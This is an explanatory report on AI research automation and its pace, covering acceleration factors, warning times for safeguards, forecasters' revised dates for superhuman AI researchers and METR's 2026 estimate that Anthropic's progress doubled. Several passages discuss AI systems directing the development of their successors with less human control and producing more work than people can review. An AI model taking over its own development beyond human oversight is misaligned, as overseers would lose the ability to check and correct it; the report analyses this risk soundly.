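# Preparing for AI research that speeds up faster than forecast

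## What it means to prepare for faster AI research than forecast

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training and testing artificial intelligence models. AI systems now do part of this work, which is usually called AI R&D automation. As their share grows, more capable models may arrive sooner than the people who write laws, build safeguards and make forecasts had planned for. Preparing for this means deciding in advance what evidence to watch, who will act on it and what they will do. The groups involved are frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), outside evaluators and governments.

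All of them plan around some assumed pace of progress, and such assumptions have often been wrong. Naam argues against any runaway in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, but even he concedes there that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### How developers build a model

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training uses huge quantities of text and practice tasks to adjust those numbers until the model does well at what its developers want. The largest training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, so researchers test their ideas on a small scale first. Suppose a researcher suspects that more worked proofs in the training data would make a model better at mathematics. She writes code to assemble the data, trains a few small models with and without the proofs, watches for crashes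 and compares the test scores. If the proofs reliably improve the scores, the developer may add them to the data for its next large run.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. AI helps more at some stages than at others, and most visibly with code. Google's parent company has reported that AI generates half of Google's new code. Anthropic put Claude's share of the code merged into its shared software at 80% in May 2026, a claim that Salvaggio (2026) treats with some suspicion in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Both companies sell coding tools. AI systems also draw charts and look for patterns across experiments. When a large training run goes wrong, people use rules of thumb and quick interventions,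 and Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI can help with this. They also cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standardised tests), in some cases more accurately than human experts.

Deciding what a laboratory should work on is harder than picking the better of two ideas. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Fifteen of them distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad, since a machine can produce any number of ideas. A year after the interviews, *Recursive Self-Improvement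 and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Companies need not disclose the systems they use internally, so this finding may not cover them.

### More AI use, faster progress and self-sustaining acceleration

People usually discuss this acceleration as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build better ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some leading companies use the term for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only for AI that does the whole job on its own. The weaker kind has existed for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that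 researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. No company has publicly shown the stronger kind. It is also important to distinguish the claims that researchers use more AI, that capabilities improve faster, and that the acceleration sustains itself, because evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Use of AI can grow a great deal while progress speeds up only a little. Suppose a project takes 12 weeks, six for writing code and six for waiting on experiments. An AI tool that makes the coding ten times as fast cuts the project to 6.6 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because the six weeks of waiting remain. Something similar may be happening in real companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls and interviews in which Anthropic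 employees with access to its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and reviews developers' risk reports, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Optimism probably also explains part of the gap. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey at Anthropic, its objections included the small sample, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys.

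The acceleration factor measures faster progress by dividing the current pace of capability progress by the pace in a stated earlier period. If scores on some index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and rise by 20 now, the factor is 2x, and one year brings two years' worth of earlier progress. The factor is hard to interpret unless the measure of progress and the baseline period are both stated. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration for its forecasting exercise in terms of growth in "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for gains in the efficiency of methods), and still found signs that some participants had understood the idea differently. AI systems may also get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at the wider range of economically valuable tasks, a possibility that *The Economics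 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes in its models. The factor also doesn't show what caused the acceleration, since a developer that buys far more chips may speed up with no help from AI.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim. It means that each gain in capability speeds research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further gains. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". A factor that rises to 2x and stays there may be alarming, but it does not meet this definition.

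How much control people keep is a separate question from how much research speeds up. In the definition that Field and colleagues gave their interviewees, the process runs without human intervention past a certain point. But a company could in principle speed up a great deal with people in charge, or hand over control and gain little speed. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, opposes letting AI control the development of its successors but defends the use of AI to improve AI as a longstanding practice in the field.

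### Why speed matters to institutions

Laws, audits and security upgrades run on calendar time. Suppose a response takes 12 months from the first evidence to the day it takes effect. If AI research stays at its earlier pace (1x), 12 months of earlier-pace progress happen during that delay. At 2x, the figure is 24 months. If the factor climbs evenly from 2x to 4x during the year, it averages 3x, and the figure is 36 months. In general, progress during the delay equals the acceleration factor added up over that time, or ∫ *a*(*t*) d*t*, where *a*(*t*) is the factor at time *t*. Shorter delays under the same three assumptions give the following figures, all in months of earlier-pace progress.

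| Length of the response | Steady 1x | Steady 2x | Climbing from 2x, on course for 4x after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 6.75 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 36 |

At a steady pace, halving the response time halves the progress made before the response takes effect. Under the climb, cutting the response from 12 months to six reduces that progress from 36 months' worth at the earlier pace to 15, so responding faster helps more when research is still speeding up. The speed-up could also exceed 4x. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research based on interviews with AI researchers that puts the possible speed-up anywhere between twofold and twentyfold. At 20x, the 12-month response would take effect after 20 years' worth of progress at the earlier pace.

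The calculation estimates how far the technology may have moved, in months of earlier progress, before a response arrives. Judging whether that much progress is dangerous requires separate evidence. Twenty-four months of it might bring little more than a better coding assistant, or it might bring a model that finds weaknesses in software faster than anyone can repair them.

Warning time is the time between the first usable evidence of acceleration and the point after which a given response no longer works. It depends on the response, since a developer can still restrict access to a model long after it is too late to prevent the theft of a copy. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and must be in place before models reach a level that is 18 months away at the earlier pace. At 1x, the warning time is 18 months and the safeguard is ready six months early. At 2x, the warning time is nine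 months and the safeguard is three months late. If the factor climbs from 2x as before, the warning time is only about seven months. Warning time starts only when somebody has usable evidence, so slow measurement leaves less time to respond, just as slow legislation does.

Faster AI research could be dangerous because, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, developers have less time to check that each new model is safe before it helps build the next. Chan and colleagues add that capabilities research may speed up more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure, and that automated researchers may produce more code and decisions than people can review. They also list effects in the other direction: AI systems leave detailed logs of their work, and AI tools can help with the checking. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them put the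 automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The 25 were those who agreed to take part out of 182 invited, not a random sample. Those who doubt that an explosion will come point mostly to bottlenecks. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven of the interviews and data in five, and academics were more sceptical than company researchers. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also judge it too weak at present, but find that it appears to be strengthening.

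These doubts concern self-sustaining acceleration. Even if they are correct, AI research could still speed up by a factor of two or three, and the 12-month safeguard in the example fails at a factor of two. The case for preparing therefore holds even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

### Who can see the acceleration, and who can act on it

Developers have by far the best view of how fast AI research is moving, because they have the test scores of unreleased models, the records of how their chips are used and their own researchers' accounts of the work. They can act within days by stopping a training run or restricting a model. They can also try pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, short of a full stop. But the fear that a rival will carry on discourages them from taking these steps.

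Safety teams inside these companies test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make them reliably do what their users and developers intend, and build the systems that monitor them. These teams may see nearly everything the developer sees. Whether they can halt a training run or a release depends on the authority management has given them. AI could also speed up their work, but Chan and colleagues note that it is unclear whether safety teams gain as much from it as other teams do.

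Outside evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive non-public data. In return, Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, and METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions. An evaluator in this position can publicly contradict a company but cannot order it to do anything.

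Governments have the widest powers, since they can require reports, fund research and ban activities, but they usually know the least about how fast AI research is moving. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by frontier developers on how much of their research AI carries out, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to better models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that policymakers find it hard to judge the rate of progress because most research happens within the frontier companies. This may become harder still, as half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their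 own use. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals, so that companies need not reveal commercial secrets.

### Four questions for any response

The same four questions apply to measures as different as a training pause, an outside inspection and an emergency law.

1. What evidence triggers action? Some plans rely on a threshold, a level of capability or research speed, set in advance, that is meant to lead to a stated action. Others leave the matter to judgement. Precision has its price here. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line becomes, the more it loses touch with the risk behind it. Anyone can check a benchmark score, which may miss the danger. "Autonomous self-improvement" names the danger, and nobody has an agreed way to measure it.

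2. Who decides? The answer may be a chief executive, a board, a regulator or a head of state. It matters whether this person sees the evidence directly or depends on a company to pass it on, and whether he or she loses money or office by acting.

3. How fast does it work? The clock starts at the first usable evidence and stops when the measure takes effect, so it includes the time for confirming the evidence, arguing about it and carrying out the decision. The figure to compare it with is the warning time for that particular response.

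4. What does it cost if the alarm is false? A false alarm means acting on an acceleration that is not real or not dangerous. The bill may include delayed products and research, ground lost to competitors, and less willingness to listen next time. A missed alarm means failing to act on an acceleration that is both real and dangerous.

The answers conflict. Better evidence makes a false alarm less likely, but gathering it takes time. If research is moving at twice its earlier pace, three months spent confirming the speedup allow as much progress as six months did before. One of the interviewees, a former researcher at a frontier company, described a similar problem with red lines, which may hinder beneficial work if they come too early and are useless if they come too late. Low-regret measures, which take few resources or are worth doing even if the acceleration never comes, avoid much of this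 difficulty because people can adopt them before they are sure of the evidence.

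## How forecasters changed their estimates in November 2026

METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed on 5 November 2026. Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, announced that it now expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. One of its forecasters had previously put the date at about 2030. The organisation is a useful example because it puts dates and numbers on its forecasts and later grades them. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) during 2027.

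The forecasts concern three milestones. An Automated Coder exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Coding is only part of research, so a forecaster can expect an Automated Coder well before an SAR, and readers can infer little from a forecaster's date for one about whether the forecaster has changed their estimate for the other.

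### Behind the scenario, then ahead of it

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated, and the surprise of November 2026 concerned this assumption.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable quantities in the *AI 2027* scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had the best model scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, by mid-2025, but the real figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. AI's speed-up of research software work was behind schedule, mainly because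 Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events that *AI 2027* fits into one year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

They then began to move their dates earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Much of their argument relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo now estimated that it was doubling every four months and Lifland every four and a half, down from five and a half for both. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought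 an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By August the organisation estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x, that the part above 1x doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. The part above 1x would then have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. The three forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder moved as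 follows.

| Forecaster | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | No forecast yet | No forecast yet | January 2029 |

The forecasts were less precise than their medians suggest. Lifland's August forecast gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

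### The revision of 10 November

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, posted in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought an SAR likely to arrive in 2027, and they gave a TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected an SAR soonest among them, had given even odds of one before 2029. Lifland's median was then about 2030, according to a statement of his that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He had shortened his estimate by about three years in less than three months. The group cited METR's report as the largest reason for the change, though not the only one.

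All these dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project settled on this condition in August, after finding that its members had been forecasting different things. It said then that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, and that it was not trying to predict how much governments or companies would hold AI back. Anyone who expects a slowdown would therefore need later dates. The November post itself calls for a pause, which would break this assumption.

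The post compares several ways of dating the SAR.

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising productivity gain per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
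| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that software progress alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the organisation's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 |

The six methods that point to 2027 or 2028 share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than six independent estimates would be. Several rely on what Anthropic or its staff report about their own work, and the full model takes its starting point from METR. An error in METR's estimate would therefore shift more than one of the dates in the same direction. But the straight-line method assumes no further acceleration from automation and still reaches an SAR in 2027, so the revision doesn't depend entirely on assuming explosive growth.

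February 2027, the most striking date in the table, is also the least well supported. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that match the report therefore means relying on the few in which progress is unusually fast. If the model was wrong about the present because of something its equations leave out, those runs may be a poor guide to next year. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had rushed the post and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that these would undermine the main result.

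The post's November claim that acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027* is based on one quantity at one company. In the scenario, AI does not speed up research as much as METR's report implies until about spring 2027. The August figure of 70–90% averaged many quantities, including revenue and benchmark scores. Both figures can be right, and the later one is not a new assessment of the scenario as a whole.

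### Where the figure of 1.7x comes from

METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before came with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x and a guess that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues turned this into a speed-up of 1.7x from AI alone. The more precise central figure is 1.9x, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another post by Mowshowitz, gives as the estimate once unreleased models count. At 1.9x, the excess over the old pace is 0.9. Crediting AI with 80% of the excess gives

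1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72,

which rounds to the figure in the post. Starting from a round 2x gives 1.8x instead, so the agreement depends on using 1.9x. It does not prove that Lifland and colleagues added things up this way. If AI and the other causes multiply one another's effects, AI's part is 1.9 to the power of 0.8, or 1.67, which also rounds to 1.7.

The result depends heavily on the 80%, which METR guessed. Anthropic was also spending more on chips and people. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain a good deal of the speed-up, though they don't establish AI's share. The next table repeats the calculation for METR's range and for smaller AI shares.

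| Share of the excess due to AI | Total speed-up of 1.3x | Total speed-up of 1.9x | Total speed-up of 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.09x | 1.27x | 1.6x |
| 50% | 1.15x | 1.45x | 2x |
| 80% | 1.24x | 1.72x | 2.6x |

Before the report, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15x and 1.3x in 2026. METR's central estimate falls within that range, and is little surprise, if AI gets 30% of the credit, but it falls far outside if AI's share is 80%. Much of the case for the November revision therefore depends on how the credit is divided between AI and money, which a chart of rising scores can't show.

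### When the feedback sustains itself

Even a true 1.7x would not settle whether the acceleration can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues reduce that question to a product of three numbers. The acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a model needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. *c* converts efficiency into capability. If the product of the three is above 1, a gain in efficiency improves models and research enough to produce a larger gain in efficiency. If it is below 1, each gain produces a smaller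 one, and the effect dies away unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both roughly tripled each year. Epoch's data put *c* at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The condition then holds if *e* exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate how far *e* was from that threshold in September 2026, they compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 ECI points apart. AI's benefit to engineers was hard to distinguish from zero at the time of the older model, while Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, well short of 15%, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also expect *e* to be rising, since one generation of models can help researchers far more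 than the last did.

A calculation shows why forecasts go wrong near the boundary. Suppose a company hires enough researchers to add one ECI point on their own. At 9% a point, the strength of the loop is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. The better model helps research produce another 0.59 of a point, which leads to another 0.34, and so on in shrinking rounds. The total is 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 points. Other values of *e* give these totals.

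| Research gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop | Total from one original point |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.59 | 2.4 points |
| 12% | 0.78 | 4.5 points |
| 14% | 0.91 | 11 points |
| 15% | 0.98 | 40 points |
| 16% | 1.04 | No limit |

Raising the research gain from 9% to 12% roughly doubles the total, but raising it from 14% to 16% takes the total from 11 points to infinity. No survey of engineers can distinguish 14% from 16%, so two forecasters could agree on nearly everything and still predict completely different outcomes. In reality, something would stop the growth before it became infinite. The paper describes "growth spurts", in which AI improves the parts of training that it is good at until the other parts limit overall progress. For example, chip code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast.

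The first number is no more certain than the second. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that include one of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Using this instead of the threefold figure, with growth in research effort unchanged, raises *r* to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would mean the loop was already self-sustaining. Other corrections would lower *r*. For example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that research effort has been growing much faster than threefold. The estimate of 9% against 15% is a reasonable central guess, but it is uncertain enough that the loop could already be self-sustaining.

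In the same model, a loop with a constant strength of 0.41 eventually raises the pace of progress to 1.7 times what it would be without the feedback, and then the pace stops rising. METR's finding of a 1.7x speed-up is therefore compatible with a loop less than half as strong as an explosion requires. A loop whose strength was rising past 1 would also produce a 1.7x speed-up at some point. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether *e* is rising, and how fast.

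### Slower forecasts and their record

Most professional and serious amateur AI forecasters had expected less. In August 2025 METR published a pilot study in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that both groups considered it plausible but unlikely, with median estimates of 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Fifteen months later, METR's range for Anthropic ran up to 3x, and its central estimate was almost halfway to that figure.

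That doesn't show the panels were wrong, since an event with an 8% chance sometimes happens, and this one has not happened yet. In addition, the pilot asked about effective compute, while METR's later figure is based on scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index. The two measures are related, since the AI Futures Project treats each tenfold increase in effective compute as a fixed number of ECI points. Still, a forecaster who gave 8% should now have a good reason for keeping that estimate.

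The panels' wider record gives another reason to doubt their forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. He says his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow. This record, which predates METR's report, supports making slow forecasts earlier, but 18 months of benchmark and revenue data is limited evidence about when a machine will replace a research staff.

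Mowshowitz, who had long expected fast progress, changed his mind less than the AI Futures Project did. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also asks why so many people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves. About six weeks before the report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, so forecasters who had taken that claim seriously had less reason to change their estimates in November.

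### Short tasks at OpenAI and Google

Later in November, Naam criticized the charts behind many of the fast forecasts. METR's time horizons come from tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. OpenAI and Google have now published figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks of various lengths in their own daily work. According to *The Real World vs the Graphs*, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is generous because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. METR time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR had warned that an expert in the particular field would finish its tasks faster, perhaps in a tenth of the time in some cases, but that explains only part of the gap.

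A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems. It equals about five doublings, so at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo assumed in April, real work would lag the charts by about 20 months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts imply. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and forecasts that extend the benchmark trend to an SAR will keep giving dates that are too early. However, five months of data from one company is a short series, and the work that staff hand to AI may become harder as the AI improves.

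Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a much smaller gap, with time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and no rapid growth in the difference. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, time horizons are around 20 times longer than on METR's. These figures are for a 50% success rate and Naam's are for 80%, which may explain part of the disagreement. An AI that often finishes long tasks but also fails some short ones will have a long time horizon at 50% and a short one at 80%.

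AI can speed up research even if it is reliable only on short tasks. If an AI system fails at one in five 16-minute tasks, an engineer can check the result and ask again. For work such as making training code run faster, a test shows immediately whether a change helped, and the system can try hundreds of versions. Naam's figures are therefore only weak evidence against the claim that AI is speeding up research now. They are much stronger evidence against the claim that a company will soon prefer AI researchers to human ones, because someone still has to notice the failures.

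### How far one redacted report should move a forecast

Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. Its co-founder McCandlish called that evidence proprietary and potentially useful to competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained there that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate needs far more and better concrete evidence. METR's researchers saw the private data, so their estimate of the current pace deserves weight as testimony. But Anthropic also withheld the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on whether the pace will keep rising, so outsiders have better grounds for changing their view of the present than their view of late 2027.

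A speed-up from AI of 1.7x is roughly the middle of what METR thinks likely, so even a reader who trusts METR completely should give only about even odds that the true figure is that high. A more sceptical reader should give less. For example, a reader might start at 4%, the probability in Kokotajlo's model, and think METR ten times as likely to publish such a finding if it is true as if it is false. That reader's odds would rise from 1:24 to 10:24, which is a probability of 29%. To reach even odds, the reader would have to think METR 24 times as likely to publish the finding if it is true, and an estimate that ranges from 1.3x to 3x is unlikely to be evidence that strong.

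Two illustrative assumptions turn these probabilities into a forecast. Let the chance of an SAR by the end of 2027 be 80% if AI is already speeding up research by 1.7x or more, and 20% if it is not. The sceptical reader's forecast then rises from 22% before the report to 38% after it, and the trusting reader's ends at 50%. That is a large rise for one report, and either result would undermine any plan that assumes no SAR before 2030. Both results are lower than the AI Futures Project's view that an SAR in 2027 is likely, but close to Mowshowitz's view.

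Other forecasters' reactions should add little to this. Many of those who changed their estimates in November were responding to the same report, so their agreement is mostly one piece of evidence counted several times. New ECI scores would be stronger evidence. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that ECI scores were rising by 15 points a year. If that was the old pace and the estimated 1.9x speedup is right, Anthropic's best models should gain about 14 points in the six months after the report, compared with seven or eight at the old pace.

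## METR's assessment of research speed inside Anthropic

METR's report persuaded many forecasters largely because an outside group had seen the data. ETV Bharat points out that, until then, AI companies had supplied most of what the public knew about the technology and its risks. METR called its access unprecedented, but Anthropic then removed most of the strongest evidence from the published version, so readers have to judge the findings largely by METR's methods.

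### What METR could see

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) puts the team at 2.5 full-time equivalents, which over 11 weeks comes to about half a year of one person's work. Anthropic supplied figures on training compute (the computing power used to train models), improvements in algorithms, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, along with its staff survey results. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a description quoted by Mowshowitz, METR says the interviews covered a wide range of topics fixed in advance but left out particularly sensitive ones.

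Anthropic also shared test scores for models it had not released. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores.

Anthropic turned down a few requests for data that it considered too sensitive, and METR described its "pipeline of information" as relatively narrow. Two Anthropic researchers did much of the work of collecting data, analysing it and commenting on METR's analysis. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably made an 11-week assessment possible, but it also means METR could have inherited their mistakes.

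METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models and usage credits. Anthropic could redact non-public information on the same terms as in METR's companion review of Anthropic's risk report, and METR could disclose whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

### Estimating a change of pace

The main public figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts old and new models on one scale by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. A single benchmark measures several years of progress poorly, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it.

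METR then dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. The last step, in its simplest form, is to draw one straight line through the scores before October 2025 and another through the scores after it. The slope of each line is a pace in points per month, and the acceleration factor is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

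Suppose a company's best model scores 100 in March 2024, 119 in October 2025 and 142 in October 2026. It gains 19 points in the first 19 months, or one a month, and 23 points in the next 12, or 1.92 a month. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the two rates, 1.92. METR's actual estimate for Anthropic was 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. This means Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years, a comparison that NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes from the report.

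The interval is wide partly because an error in a score near the bend in the line affects the estimated rates on both sides of it. If the October 2025 model's score is too low, the earlier period looks slower than it was and the later one looks faster. The next table shows the effect of changing only that score in the example.

| Score in October 2025 | Earlier pace, points a month | Later pace, points a month | Acceleration factor |
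|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 0.84 | 2.17 | 2.6x |
| 119 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.9x |
| 122 | 1.16 | 1.67 | 1.4x |

An error of up to three points in either direction could put the estimate anywhere from 1.4x to 2.6x. A fit to more models would be less sensitive to any one score, but a frontier developer produces only a few leading models a year.

### What could mislead the estimate

METR's 95% interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, it doesn't allow for the choice of which models to include, or for assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The assumptions about difficulty determine how many points an improvement earns. If a new model solves half the problems its predecessor couldn't, whether it should gain five points or ten depends on how much harder those problems are assumed to be than the ones both models can solve. When METR varied this assumption,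 its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1x, which is hardly any, to 2.9x, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The benchmark scores alone are therefore weaker evidence than the interval suggests. METR also relied on evidence the public can't see to reach its wider conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 1.3x to 3x range for this conclusion is the team's judgement of what would not surprise them, whereas 1.5x to 2.8x is a statistical interval for one index. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project accepted the central estimate of about 2x.

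A single leap can also look like a faster trend. In the example, the company might have gained its 23 points in the last year through a steady 12 plus an extra 11 from one unusually good model. It would then gain only 12 points next year, instead of the 23 it would gain if the faster pace lasted. Mowshowitz concedes that anyone looking only at public models could argue for a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and no other change. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says these models also explain why METR's 1.9x is higher than the 1.7x that Anthropic had published in the system card (the technical document issued with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5.

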